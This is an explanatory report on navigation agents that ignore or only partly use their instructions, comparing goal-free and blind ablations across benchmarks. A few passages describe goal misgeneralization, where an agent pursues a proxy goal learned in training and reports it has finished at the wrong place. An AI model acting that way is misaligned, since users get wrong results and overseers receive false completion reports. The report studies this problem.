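# Navigation agents that ignore the specified goal

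## What a navigation agent is told, and what counts as ignoring it

Embodied navigation is a branch of artificial intelligence research in which a robot must move through a building to a place that a person has specified. The robot is usually simulated, and the buildings are often 3D scans of real homes and offices. The program that controls the robot, called the agent, receives pictures from a camera on the robot and picks one of a few actions at each step, typically moving forward a short distance, turning left, turning right, or stopping. Researchers train agents to imitate recorded routes, or they use reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and learns to favor those that lead to a higher numerical reward. They then place the agent in a building, give it a goal, and count how often it arrives.

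An agent that reaches the goal may not have followed its instruction. Homes resemble one another and recorded routes tend to have similar lengths, and an agent can learn to exploit both facts. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, trained agents without the instruction or without sight, and some of them matched or beat agents that had both. So an agent that receives the instruction may have learned to ignore it, and this may not be apparent from its score. AI safety researchers have a related worry that a capable agent may travel efficiently to the wrong place because it learned a goal other than the intended one during training.

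### The tasks

By 2018 research groups were using many incompatible versions of the navigation task, and a working group tried to standardise them in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018). The group sorted the tasks by whether the goal was a point in space, an object of some category, or an area such as a kitchen. It noted that a person can also convey a goal with a picture or in ordinary language. Four of these tasks are relevant to this report.

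In point-goal navigation, the agent receives the goal's coordinates relative to its starting position. The version in *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) is typical. The robot has no map of the building, it must stop within 0.2 metres of the goal, and the episode fails after 500 actions. Nothing visible in the room marks the goal, so an agent that ignores the coordinates probably has little other information about where to go.

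In object-goal navigation, the agent is given a word such as "chair" instead of coordinates. It starts at a random place in an unfamiliar building and has to find a chair. The surroundings can help a great deal in this task, since beds, for example, are usually in bedrooms.

In image-goal navigation, the agent receives a photograph. Zhu, Mottaghi and colleagues (2016), in *Target-driven Visual Navigation in Indoor Scenes using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, asked the agent to reach the spot and viewpoint from which the photograph was taken. Later versions often chose that spot at random. Krantz, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Specific Image Goal Navigation*, pointed out that such a photograph may show only a wall or a hallway. Their replacement task uses a picture of one particular object, which the agent has to find.

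The last task is following a written route, and its standard benchmark is Room-to-Room, or R2R. Anderson, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Vision-and-Language Navigation*, built it from panoramic photographs of 90 real buildings. They sampled start and goal positions, mostly in different rooms, computed the shortest path between them, and kept 7,189 paths of at least 5 metres with four to six hops between viewpoints. Crowd workers wrote three instructions for each path, averaging 29 words each. One instruction is to go up the stairs, to the right, past a bathroom and to the side of a bed. An episode succeeds if the agent stops less than 3 metres from the end of the path.

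In test buildings that were not used in training, an agent that picked a random direction and took five steps forward succeeded in 13.2% of episodes, the neural network that the R2R team trained in 20.4%, and people in 86.4%. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) reports that the general-purpose model Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 82 of 100 episodes of R2R-CE, a later version of the task in which the agent moves through continuous space instead of jumping between viewpoints.

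### The policy and the score

A policy is the rule that turns what the agent has observed and been told into its next action. In symbols it is

$$\pi(a \mid o, g),$$

the probability of action *a* given the observation *o* and the goal input *g*. The observation includes the history: everything the agent has seen and done so far in the episode. The goal input is the instruction, the object name, the coordinate or the photograph. Notation varies between groups. Sun, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *NavBind*, a test of whether agents follow route instructions, write the instruction and the history as *I* and *H*, but the structure is the same.

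Making the goal *g* an input lets a single network serve many destinations. As Zhu and colleagues explained in 2016, the standard deep reinforcement learning of the time trained one network per goal, with the goal "hardcoded in neural network parameters", so every new destination required training again. However, a network that receives *g* doesn't have to use it. Training can produce weights that cancel *g* out, and the result is still formally a goal-conditioned policy.

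Two numbers dominate the scoring. The success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent stops close enough to the goal. The stop has to be deliberate: Anderson and colleagues recommended that passing near the goal should earn nothing unless the agent signals that it has finished. They also proposed SPL, success weighted by path length, which discounts each success by the length of the detour:

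$$\text{SPL} = \operatorname{mean}\left( S \cdot \frac{\ell}{\max(p,\, \ell)} \right)$$

The mean runs over all the test episodes. For each episode, *S* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, *ℓ* is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and *p* is the length of the path the agent took. Suppose an agent runs four episodes, each with a shortest path of 10 metres. It takes the shortest path in the first, wanders for 20 metres before reaching the goal in the second, stops just outside the permitted radius in the third, and never moves in the fourth. The four terms are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, so the success rate is 50% and the SPL is 0.375. The near miss scores the same as never moving, a fault of the measure that Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020) acknowledged in *ObjectNav Revisited*.

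The goal input affects these numbers only because it determines which stopping places count as successes. Neither formula has a term for why the agent stopped where it did.

### What the agent is told and what training pays for

"The specified goal" can mean the content of *g*, which is what the agent is told in a given episode, or it can mean what the agent is rewarded for during training. Ideally the two agree. *Visual Representations for Semantic Target Driven Navigation* (2018), for instance, gives the policy the name of the target object and sets the reward to minus the distance to that object. *InfoBot* (Goyal, Islam and colleagues, 2019) likewise describes the goal input as information about what the environment will reward in the current episode.

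An agent can miss its designers' goal because it was never told what the goal was. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still ran to the corner. It had no goal input, so it was not ignoring an instruction.

The instruction and the reward can also differ because the instruction specifies more than the reward measures. An R2R instruction describes a route, while the usual reward depends only on reaching the end of it. In *Stay on the Path*, Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues (2019) measured how this affects an agent. They first joined R2R routes end to end, so that the described path often bends away from the direct one. Then they trained the same type of network on the same instructions with two different rewards. One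 gave credit for getting closer to the destination and stopping there. The other gave credit for stopping there and for keeping to the described path, as measured by a score they called CLS. CLS multiplies how closely the agent's path passes by each point of the described path by how well the length of the agent's path fits the part of the described path it covered.

At test time, in unseen buildings, Jain and colleagues cut the instructions down to about the last five words. The CLS of the agent trained to follow the path fell from 34.6 to 25.3. The agent trained only to reach the goal scored 20.4 with either the full instruction or the fragment. Jain and colleagues concluded that this second agent does not rely significantly on its instructions. That is a little too strong, because its success rate fell from 28.6% to 23.4% with the fragment and to 19.0% with no instruction. It seems to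 have used the instruction mostly to work out where to end up, which is what it was rewarded for.

### Four things that "ignoring the goal" can mean

People use the phrase for at least four different situations, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

A benchmark has a *dispensable goal* if some policy with no goal input, π(*a* | *o*), can score about as well as the policies that have one. This depends on the combination of buildings, goals and scoring rule, so changing the permitted stopping radius could change the answer. A goal-free agent that scores this well proves that the goal is dispensable, but a low score is weaker evidence that the goal is needed, because somebody may yet train a better goal-free agent.

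A *goal-insensitive agent* is a trained agent whose behaviour stays the same when its goal input changes, so π(*a* | *o*, *g*) = π(*a* | *o*, *g′*) for different goals *g* and *g′* that both make sense in the scene. The term describes the agent, and knowing which benchmark the agent trained on is not enough to tell whether the term applies.

A model can use an input even when it could often get the right answer without it. The best-known example comes from language research. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. On one standard dataset, a model that sees only the hypothesis is right 70% of the time, against 91% for a model that sees both, which suggests that the second model might be ignoring the premise too. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines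 show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took 600 examples from two datasets, all of which a simple or partial-input model had got right, and made eight kinds of edit to the context so that the correct answer changed. The full-input models gave the new correct answer in 75% to 90% of cases for seven kinds of edit and in 42% for the eighth. So they were mostly using the context, even though they could have got many of the original answers right without it.

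That result does not automatically hold elsewhere. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and datasets and finds that some models relied on the partial input, depending on the task and the data. If a task can be done without the specified goal, there is reason to test whether each agent uses the goal.

*Partial goal use* also describes an agent, one that responds to some of what it is told and not to the rest. If it is told to turn left at the piano and stop by the bed, it might find a bed by whatever route is convenient. The agent that Jain and colleagues rewarded only for reaching the destination seems to be an example.

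A *proxy goal* is something that coincided with the intended goal during training and that the agent pursues instead. The term also describes an agent, but always in relation to its training. An agent with a proxy goal may still be sensitive to its input. For example, an agent might learn to go to the kitchen when told "refrigerator" and to the bedroom when told "bed". Its behaviour changes with every change of goal, but if the refrigerator is moved to the garage, the agent will still go to the kitchen and report that it has finished.

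### Hard cases

Consider a corridor with one exit. Whatever the agent has been told, the right action is to walk forward, and a perfect agent will behave identically under every goal. Goyal and colleagues give a tidy version in which the agent starts at the foot of a T-shaped maze and the possible goals lie at the two ends of the crossbar. Only the junction requires a decision that depends on the goal. They define a default policy by averaging over goals,

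$$\pi_0(a \mid o) = \sum_g p(g)\,\pi(a \mid o, g),$$

where *p(g)* is how often each goal occurs. In the corridor a perfect agent's policy equals its default policy, and at the junction the two differ. The definition of a goal-insensitive agent therefore needs a restriction: it applies at places where different goals call for different actions. Without the restriction, an average over all the steps of a long route would make even a perfect agent look mostly indifferent to its instructions.

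In a house full of chairs, the instruction "find a chair" doesn't specify which one. Batra and colleagues recommended that any instance of the category should count. They noted that an agent that starts near one chair and stops at a distant one has therefore succeeded, but with a low SPL. In the object-goal data of the 2020 Habitat Challenge, an annual navigation contest, a building had about four instances of each target category on average. *OpenFrontier* (2026) still counts a stop within one metre of any instance as a success, provided the object is visible from there.

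An agent that walks to the nearest chair has therefore done what it was told. By this rule, an agent that walks to the dining table whatever goal it is given also succeeds when told "chair" or "table", and only a goal such as "toilet" will reveal that it ignores its input. An agent in that house can reach the first two goals without using the input, so success doesn't show whether it did use it. Krantz and colleagues' version of the image task closes this gap by requiring the agent to reach the specific object pictured, so stopping at a different bed from the one in the picture is a failure. Whether a walk counts as following the goal can therefore depend on how the goal is specified. At the opposite extreme, the photograph of a blank wall barely specifies a goal, so an agent that gets nothing out of it is hardly ignoring one.

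An agent that reaches the named place by the wrong route has done nothing wrong under the original R2R rules. The R2R team told crowd workers that someone following their directions need not take the exact path, and left the agent's path out of the scoring because many instructions do not specify one. Jain and colleagues objected that a robot that departs from its instructions may pass through places it was meant to avoid, such as the part of a damaged building most likely to collapse. In their illustration, an agent that cuts straight to the destination gets a perfect SPL of 1.0, while one that roughly follows a winding instruction gets 0.17. CLS reverses the order, giving the first agent 0.23 and the second 0.87. The survey *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2022) accordingly separates measures of arrival from measures of path fidelity.

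Whether this agent ignored its goal depends on the instruction. If the instruction only described a destination, the agent did not ignore it. If the instruction specified a route, it is natural to suspect partial goal use, although the agent may have registered the route and failed to follow it. Taking the correct route does not prove that an agent used the route description either. Every reference path in R2R is a shortest path, so an agent that heads straight for the destination will tend to follow the described route anyway.

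### Why the success rate cannot separate them

In an invented benchmark, an agent stands at a junction between two rooms. The left room has a red chair and a window, and the right room has a blue chair and a lamp. The goal is "the red chair" in 80 of 100 episodes and "the blue chair" in the other 20. The table shows where four agents, each scoring 80%, would go under three changes.

| Agent | Success rate | Told "the blue chair" | Told "the lamp" | Told "the red chair", window now on the right |
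|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the whole goal, but stops too far away in 20 episodes | 80% | right | right | left |
| Always goes left | 80% | left | left | left |
| Uses the noun but not the colour, and takes the nearer chair, on the left | 80% | left | right | left |
| Heads for the window | 80% | left | left | right |

The second agent is goal-insensitive, the third shows partial goal use, and the fourth has a proxy goal. The fourth is also goal-insensitive, and only moving the window shows what it is heading for. If these are the best agents anyone has trained, the goal also looks dispensable, since an agent that never received it could go left every time and do as well. A perfect agent would score 100%, so attending to the goal can add at most 20 points. SPL does not distinguish the agents either, since all four get 0.8 if each walks directly to wherever it is going.

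Real agents show the same pattern. Sun and colleagues found 3,252 forks where two instructions, identical up to that point, send an agent down different branches. They kept only forks where the correct actions diverge within four steps, which avoids the corridor problem. Of the four agents they tested, Uni-NaVid had the highest published success rate, 56.1%, on unseen buildings in RxR-CE, a benchmark similar to R2R-CE. It produced exactly the same actions under both instructions in 85.79% of the forks. StreamVLN, with a success rate of 54.4%, did so in 32.41%. StreamVLN therefore responded to the instruction far more often, although its success rate was less than two points lower. Sun and colleagues caution that they spliced the instructions together from existing ones, which may read oddly at the join, and that their test would miss any response after the fourth action. Both agents received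 the same spliced instructions, however.

Current agents do not generally disregard language. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) altered the images, instructions and visual memory of agents built on large vision-language models, and found that the agents' decisions were sensitive to all three. The two findings are compatible because an agent can be sensitive to an instruction without taking the branch it names.

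A low score is also hard to interpret. Krantz and colleagues trained a network for 3.5 billion steps on their single-object task. It fitted the training buildings but succeeded in only 5.5% of validation episodes. It may have ignored the photograph or failed to recognise the object from a new angle, and either could explain the low success rate.

If an agent succeeds far more often than any agent without the goal could, it must be using the goal somehow. Claude Opus 5.5's 82 successes in 100 R2R-CE episodes almost certainly meet that standard, but the agent may still have used the goal only partially. In 11 of the 18 failures, it matched the instruction to the most conspicuous candidate at a branch and never reversed that choice. The same habit would have been scored as a success wherever the most conspicuous doorway was the right one.

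## Agents trained without the instruction or without sight

Researchers can test whether a benchmark requires the goal by training an agent that never receives it. In this procedure, called an ablation, they remove one input from an existing agent, retrain it from scratch and compare its score with the original's. Thomason and colleagues ran ablations on R2R and on two benchmarks in which an agent has to find an object and answer a question about it, using the code that each benchmark's creators had released. The agents they trained are weak by current standards, but the ablations mainly tested the data, and newer benchmarks still reuse R2R's routes.

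### How to remove an input

At each step, the agents choose an action from four inputs:

$$a_t = M(V_t,\, L,\, a_{t-1};\, W)$$

Here *V* is the current image, *L* is the instruction or question, *a*ₜ₋₁ is the agent's previous action, and *W* states which moves are possible from where the agent stands. To remove the instruction, Thomason and colleagues replaced *L* with a vector of zeros. The network keeps the same layers and number of parameters, but the part that processes language gets the same zeros in every episode. Cutting that part out would have made the network smaller, and the smaller size could have explained a lower score.

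They trained three reduced agents for each navigation task. One had sight but no instruction, another had the instruction but no sight, and the third had neither. All three kept their past action and *W*, which let even a blind agent tell when a wall stood in front of it.

Only the scores of agents trained without the instruction show whether agents can navigate without the goal. The blind agent still receives the goal, and its score shows how much of a route it can follow from words alone. The study's most surprising result is the blind agent's, so that result is weak evidence that agents ignore instructions.

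Zeroing an input before training also differs from blanking it after training, which a later section covers. An agent trained with instructions may behave erratically when given an empty one, while an agent trained on zeros has had all of its training to learn to navigate without the input.

### R2R under two kinds of training

The results on R2R depended heavily on how the agents were trained. In teacher forcing, the agent predicts an action at each viewpoint and the training algorithm corrects the prediction, but the agent always takes the recorded action, so it never visits a viewpoint off the recorded route. In student forcing, the agent samples an action from its own predictions and often leaves the route. Wherever it ends up, the algorithm gives the next action on the shortest path to the goal as the correct one. Student forcing usually works better. *Are You Looking?* (Hu, Fried and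 colleagues, 2019), a study of two later R2R agents, suggests that this is because an agent under test also has to continue from wherever its own choices have led.

The table gives the success rates, in percent, that Thomason and colleagues measured on R2R's validation routes. The last row is for an untrained program that picks a random direction and takes up to five steps forward.

| Inputs | Teacher forcing, seen | Teacher forcing, unseen | Student forcing, seen | Student forcing, unseen |
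|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, sight, past action | 27.1 | 19.6 | 38.6 | 21.8 |
| Sight, past action | 21.2 | 16.6 | 30.6 | 13.3 |
| Instruction, past action | 23.0 | 22.1 | 15.4 | 13.9 |
| Past action only | 18.5 | 17.1 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| None (random direction) | 15.9 | 16.3 | 15.9 | 16.3 |

With teacher forcing, the blind agent beat the full agent in unseen buildings. Thomason and colleagues suggest that the images there may have added more noise than useful information. The agent with sight but no instruction came within three points of the full agent, and an agent with neither came within 2.5 points. In these buildings, the instruction and images together therefore added almost nothing to what an agent could learn from patterns in the order of actions.

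With student forcing, the full agent regained the lead, at 21.8% against 13.3% without the instruction and 13.9% without sight. Thomason and colleagues think the extra exploration and practice may have helped the full agent connect words to images. They may be right, but the full agent gained only 2.2 points in unseen buildings, and most of the new gap came from the reduced agents getting worse. The agent with only its past action fell from 17.1% to 3.2%. This is probably because the right action for an agent that has strayed from the route depends on where it is, and an agent with neither sight nor instruction cannot work that out. Patterns in the recorded routes stop predicting the right action, so training no longer teaches them.

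The gap under student forcing exaggerates how much the instruction helped, because the full agent should be compared with the best goal-free agent, however that agent was trained. In unseen buildings, the best goal-free score was 17.1%, from teacher forcing, and the best full score was 21.8%, from student forcing. By this comparison, the instruction added 4.7 points. In buildings from the training set, it added eight points over the student-forced agent with sight but no instruction. That agent reached 30.6%, perhaps because it had learned where routes in those buildings tend to go. The student-forcing figures are each agent's best score at any point in training, so a difference of a point or two means little.

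### Where a goal-free agent gets its points

The untrained program's 16.3% shows how much R2R's design helps an agent that knows nothing. Routes have four to six hops, so an agent that stops after five will usually have travelled about the right distance. According to *Vision-and-Language Navigation*, viewpoints are 2.25 metres apart on average and an agent may stop up to 3 metres from the goal, so an agent that stops one viewpoint short will often still succeed. Each viewpoint has about four neighbours on average, which leaves few wrong directions to choose. The simulator also lists the viewpoints the agent can reach next, so the agent cannot walk into a wall.

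Training also lets an agent learn patterns in the recorded routes. Thomason and colleagues counted how often each action follows each other action, and found that a few sequences are much more common than the rest. An agent can memorise rules such as not turning left immediately after turning right, or moving forward an average number of times. When trained with teacher forcing, an agent given only its previous action used these rules to do slightly better than the untrained program.

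In *Beyond the Nav-Graph*, Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues (2020) moved R2R's routes into a continuous simulator, which made it possible to separate the effect of the fixed viewpoints from that of the routes. The agent moves 0.25 metres or turns 15 degrees at a time and can get stuck on furniture. About 77% of the routes could be transferred, and a typical one takes 56 actions. The resulting benchmark, VLN-CE, is the source of the R2R-CE scores mentioned earlier. An untrained program that picks a random heading and takes 37 steps forward, the average length of a route, succeeded in 3% of unseen episodes. Krantz and colleagues warn against comparing that figure directly with the 16.3% on R2R, but the large drop suggests that most of the untrained program's success on R2R depended on the fixed viewpoints.

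They then trained a simple agent with different inputs removed. In unseen buildings, it succeeded in 20% of episodes with all inputs and 17% without the instruction. It also succeeded in 17% without colour images but with a depth camera, in 4% without depth, and in 0% without any vision. Removing the viewpoints therefore eliminated the blind agent's success but barely affected the agent without a goal. Blind success on R2R seems to have depended on the simulator, whereas goal-free success depended on regularities in the routes, which an agent can exploit anywhere once it can see well enough to avoid obstacles. The agent's path also hardly changed without the instruction. On a measure of how closely it matches the reference path, where 1 is perfect, the agent scored 0.43 with the instruction and 0.42 without.

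Krantz and colleagues ran these ablations on their simplest agent, which only imitated recorded routes. The same network reached 26% when they also trained it on situations its own actions had led to, and their best agent reached 32%. They did not train goal-free versions of either. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 82 of 100 R2R-CE episodes, so far above 17% that the goal no longer looks dispensable on that benchmark. It looked dispensable in 2020 partly because the agents with the goal performed so poorly.

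### Agents that could not see

Hu and colleagues tested whether better R2R agents would also do as well without visual input. They trained and tested two of the strongest designs of the time, Speaker-Follower and Self-Monitoring, with the image features set to zero. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Agent and training | Seen, with sight | Seen, blind | Unseen, with sight | Unseen, blind |
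|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker-Follower, student forcing | 53.3 | 29.7 | 29.0 | 31.7 |
| Speaker-Follower, teacher forcing | 40.4 | 34.1 | 29.0 | 35.2 |
| Self-Monitoring, student forcing | 62.8 | 36.1 | 40.5 | 39.7 |
| Self-Monitoring, teacher forcing | 44.0 | 34.3 | 32.8 | 32.2 |

Sight helped the agents a lot in familiar buildings, but in unseen ones it made almost no difference to Self-Monitoring and made Speaker-Follower worse. Hu and colleagues suspect that the agents overfitted to the R2R training set, which has only 61 buildings. An agent might learn, for example, to connect the word "staircase" with one particular staircase. Giving Speaker-Follower the names of detected objects alongside the image features raised its success rate in unseen buildings from 29.0% to 39.8%, which fits that explanation.

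A blind agent can follow many instructions when it can move only between fixed viewpoints. If the instruction is to turn left at the couch and there is only one place to turn left, the agent does not need to find the couch. It can also go straight for five metres and stop without seeing anything. The agents in this study choose directly among neighbouring viewpoints, so they have the layout of possible routes even without images. That may be why they coped with student forcing much better than the blind agent that Thomason and colleagues trained. In *Multimodal Attention Networks for Low-Level Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2019), however, a blinded agent succeeded only when the instruction mentioned no objects or visual properties, and almost all R2R instructions mention at least one of these.

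The blind agents must have relied on their instructions. Blind Self-Monitoring's 39.7% is more than twice what any goal-free agent scored in unseen buildings in the study by Thomason and colleagues. The networks differ, but it is hard to see what besides the instructions could explain so many extra successes.

Sighted and blind Self-Monitoring agents nearly tied in unseen buildings, but an experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests that the sighted agent was still using its images there. They averaged the outputs of pairs of separately trained agents at each step. Two blind agents together succeeded in 41.0% of unseen episodes, two sighted agents in 43.5%, and one of each in 46.9%. If sighted agents had been doing the same thing as blind ones, the mixed pair should have had no advantage. The sighted agent often succeeded on instructions where the blind one failed, and the reverse must have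 happened about as often, since their average success rates were nearly equal.

The same problem affects every comparison between an agent with the goal and an agent without it. On VLN-CE, the full agent's 20 successes in 100 could include all 17 of the goal-free agent's successes or none of them. The tie proves that an agent can score 17% on the benchmark without the goal, but not that the full agent, which has different weights, ignores its instruction. To test that, researchers have to change the full agent's input, as Makowski and colleagues did.

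### Kitchens and questions

Thomason and colleagues repeated their ablations on a task they called THOR-Nav, in which the agent starts at a random place in a simulated kitchen and must approach the fridge, garbage can or microwave, depending on a question. In kitchens from the training set, the full agent succeeded in 77.7% of episodes, the agent without the question in 35.6%, the blind agent in 4.03% and the agent given only its past action in 4.53%. A program that took 100 random actions succeeded in 2.18%.

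If the three objects came up equally often, an agent that always found its way but had to guess the object would succeed about a third of the time, close to the goal-free agent's 35.6%. The goal-free agent seems to have learned its way around those kitchens without being able to tell which object to approach, so the goal clearly mattered there. Nothing in the random program's performance suggested that a goal-free agent could get anywhere near 35.6%, which is why Thomason and colleagues recommend training an agent without each input instead of using random behaviour as a baseline. In unseen kitchens, the full agent fell to 18.08% and the agent without the question to 7.50%.

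In Embodied Question Answering (EQA), an agent has to find an object in a simulated house and answer a question about it, such as the colour of the bathtub. Navigation is scored by the agent's final distance from the object. Starting 30 actions away, the full agent finished an average of 4.17 metres from the object, compared with 4.11 without the question, 4.64 without sight and 4.53 with neither (only the past action). From 50 actions away, the full agent and the agent without the question tied at 8.83 metres. From 10 actions away, the agent with neither the question nor sight did best, at 0.893 metres against 0.971 for the full agent.

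Thomason and colleagues took this as a sign that the full agent doesn't use the question when it navigates. They may well be right, because an agent that uses the question properly should end up closer to the object than one that never received it. But the question could still have changed the full agent's path without bringing it any closer. A direct test would run the same agent from the same starting point with two different questions and compare the paths.

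They also tested the answering part separately, giving the agents views from the correct route. The full network answered 64.0% of questions correctly, a network with only the question 48.8%, one with only the images 44.2%, and a program that always gives the most common answer 19.8%. The question alone can help predict the answer because, for example, half of all bathtubs in the data are grey. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) had already shown that models with only the question could match or beat agents that explored the house. *Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (2019) confirmed that such a model answered better than any other method in its comparison, although the model navigated no better than random. A high answer score therefore did not show that an agent had found the object and looked at it.

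Such biases are avoidable. In IQUAD, the dataset from which Thomason and colleagues built THOR-Nav, objects are placed at random so that the answer can't be predicted from the question or the room alone. The full network answered 88.3% of IQUAD questions correctly. The networks with only one input scored 43.5% and 41.7%, compared with 41.7% for guessing.

### Benchmarks meant to require both inputs

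Ku, Anderson and colleagues (2020) tried to remove the regularities from navigation too. They built *Room-Across-Room* (RxR) because they worried that agents could do well on R2R while mostly ignoring the language. They chose routes of widely varying length, so that an agent can't just stop after five hops, and allowed routes to approach the goal indirectly. RxR's routes average 14.9 metres, against 9.4 for R2R, and 44.5% are not the shortest path to the goal. People following the instructions still reached the goal 93.9% of the time.

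Changing the routes makes habits less effective, but it can't ensure that an agent uses its instructions. On the continuous version of RxR, the agent Uni-NaVid usually took the same actions under two different instructions.

*ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) covers household tasks that require handling objects as well as navigating, such as rinsing a mug and putting it in the coffee maker. Its 25,743 written directives each include an overall goal and step-by-step instructions. Neither an agent trained without language nor one trained without vision completed any of the validation tasks, and Shridhar and colleagues concluded that both inputs are necessary.

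The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it was thin. The full agent completed only 2.4% of tasks in familiar rooms and 0.1% in unseen ones, while people completed 91%. When every agent fails almost every task, removing an input can't show much about what the task requires. The agents also earned partial credit for conditions they met along the way, such as slicing the potato. In familiar rooms, the full agent met 9.4% of these conditions, compared with 5.9% without language and 5.7% without vision. In unseen rooms, the three scored 6.8%, 6.5% and 6.8%, so adding language or vision had no visible effect there.

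Shridhar and colleagues learned more by testing one step of a job at a time. They moved the agent through a correct demonstration up to a certain point and let it attempt the next step alone. They scored each step by its success rate, reduced for unnecessary actions. In familiar rooms, the agent without language scored 87% at heating an object, and the agent with language scored 85%. An agent that has just carried a potato to a microwave hardly needs an instruction to heat it. For walking to the next place, the scores were 28% without language and 49% with it, so navigation was one of the steps where the instruction mattered most. In unseen rooms, the difference in navigation scores shrank to 17% against 21%.

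Vision also mattered less for planning than for finding objects. *Visually-Grounded Planning without Vision* (2020) reports that language models could predict detailed ALFRED plans well from the written goal alone. A plan to find a knife, slice the potato and heat it follows mostly from common sense, but the agent needs sight to locate the knife.

### Recent checks

Some groups still train agents without instructions in 2026. In *Language-Conditioned World Modeling for Visual Navigation*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an agent one photograph and an instruction, and it must produce the whole route without seeing anything further. The agent uses a world model, a network that predicts what the camera would see after each action. The routes come from recordings of real robots, and an episode succeeds if the predicted route ends within one average step of the true goal.

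Removing the instruction lowered the success rates of two agents by four to eight percentage points. The main agent succeeded in 43% of episodes in familiar settings and 19% in unseen ones with instructions, and in 35% and 15% without them. The second agent, which predicts actions and images with a single network, fell from 42% to 34% in familiar settings and from 27% to 19% in unseen ones.

The agents without instructions may still have received the goal, so these figures may not be another case where the goal was nearly dispensable. Dong and colleagues trained the main agent's world model without language, but the policy that picks the actions has its own instruction input, which they do not mention removing. In the single-network design, they removed the instruction only from the step that predicts images. The results probably measure how much language helps an agent imagine the route.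 They can't establish how well an agent would do if it were never told where to go.

Experiments with robot arms show more clearly when an instruction is needed. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) describes a policy trained with and without language on LIBERO, a group of manipulation benchmarks. On LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share the same scene, removing language cut the success rate from 95.8% to 9.2%, about the rate expected from picking one of the ten tasks at random. On the other LIBERO benchmarks, removing language lowered the success rate by at most 11.2 points. On RoboTwin 2.0, where each scene belongs to a single task, the success rate rose by about 2.7 points without language.

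Without the instruction, a policy can only guess the task from the scene. The researchers checked this by having the network name the task from the first image. Its naming accuracy closely tracked its success rate on each LIBERO benchmark, and was 8.6% on LIBERO-Goal. The network had evidently learned to carry out the tasks but lacked the information about which one to do.

An ordinary benchmark score may not show that an agent relies on the scene instead of the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a robot policy trained on images alone succeeded in 44.6% of episodes over 24 tabletop tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, compared with 47.8% for one that also had instructions. The training and test scenes were very similar, so the task could usually be inferred from the image. *Measuring Language Transfer in Robot Policies* (2026) notes that developers routinely report success on benchmarks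 of this kind as evidence of instruction following. It credits LIBERO with varying the goal independently of the scene, and CALVIN, another manipulation benchmark, with giving a chain of different instructions in one shared scene. A navigation benchmark can do the same in a house with many possible destinations by sending agents from one starting point to several of them.

Other groups test for shortcuts without training an agent that lacks the instruction or sight. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost on Campus*, reconstructed parts of a university campus in 3D and asked general-purpose vision-language models to reach the place shown in a photograph. They chose an outdoor setting partly because an indoor agent can exploit associations, such as the one between refrigerators and kitchens. Over 150 episodes, a random policy stopped within 5 metres of the goal 0.7% of the time, and one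 that favoured moving forward did so 2.7% of the time. A program that always took the action whose view best matched the photograph succeeded in 6.7% of episodes, and Qwen3.5-27B succeeded in 36.7%.

The benchmark also includes multiple-choice questions about space, and Zheng and colleagues gave these to Qwen3.5-27B with all the images removed. On five of the six kinds of question, the model did no better than always picking the most common answer would. On questions about which movements produced a series of views, for example, it scored 44.2% without images, which is far above the 16.7% expected from chance but below the 46.6% from always picking the most common answer. On the sixth kind, which concerns where an object ends up as the camera moves, the model scored 33.0% without images against 26.0% for the most common answer, so the wording probably contained some clues to the answers.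 With images it scored 50.0%.

The navigation checks rule out blind luck and simple image matching as explanations for the 36.7% result. They are weaker than the ablations on R2R because none of the simple programs had a chance to learn anything about the routes. On THOR-Nav, a random program would have revealed almost nothing of what a trained agent could do without the goal. This weakness matters less here because Zheng and colleagues did not train Qwen3.5-27B on their campus, so it had no chance to memorise typical routes there. The model could still have relied on general habits, such as following the pavement until something conspicuous appears. Running it without the goal photograph would show how far those habits take it, but Zheng and colleagues do not report that test.

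## Finding objects without using the name of the object

In object-goal navigation the instruction is a single word, such as "toilet", and an agent can do much of the task before it needs that word. *Learning Object-conditioned Exploration using Distributed Soft Actor Critic* (2020) splits the task into recognising the object, exploring an unknown building, and controlling the robot's movements. To find out whether an agent uses its goal, it helps to separate choosing where to explore, recognising the toilet when it comes into view, and stopping beside it. The agent needs the target's name to recognise it and to stop, but it can explore without the name by looking everywhere.

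Unlike the goal-free agent in THOR-Nav, the agents in this section receive the object's name, but some of them don't use it until the object is in front of the camera.

### Frontier exploration

The standard way to look everywhere is frontier exploration, which Brian Yamauchi proposed in 1997. The robot starts with a blank map divided into small squares. As its depth camera measures distances, the mapping software marks squares as free floor or obstacle and leaves the rest as unexplored. A frontier is a place where free floor borders unexplored space, such as a doorway the robot has not yet looked through. In the basic version, which *VoroNav* (Wu, Mu and colleagues, 2024) uses as a baseline, the robot picks the nearest frontier, and a path planner finds a route there around the known obstacles. On the way, the camera sees more of the building, so the old frontier disappears and new ones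 open up beyond it. The robot repeats this process and, given enough time, sees everything it can reach.

None of these steps uses the name of the target. To turn exploration into a search, researchers add an object detector. Chaplot, Gandhi and colleagues (2020), in *Object Goal Navigation using Goal-Oriented Semantic Exploration*, built a baseline of this kind, in which an off-the-shelf network labels the objects in each camera image. When one of the labels matches the target, a planner drives the robot to that object. The policy therefore has two parts:

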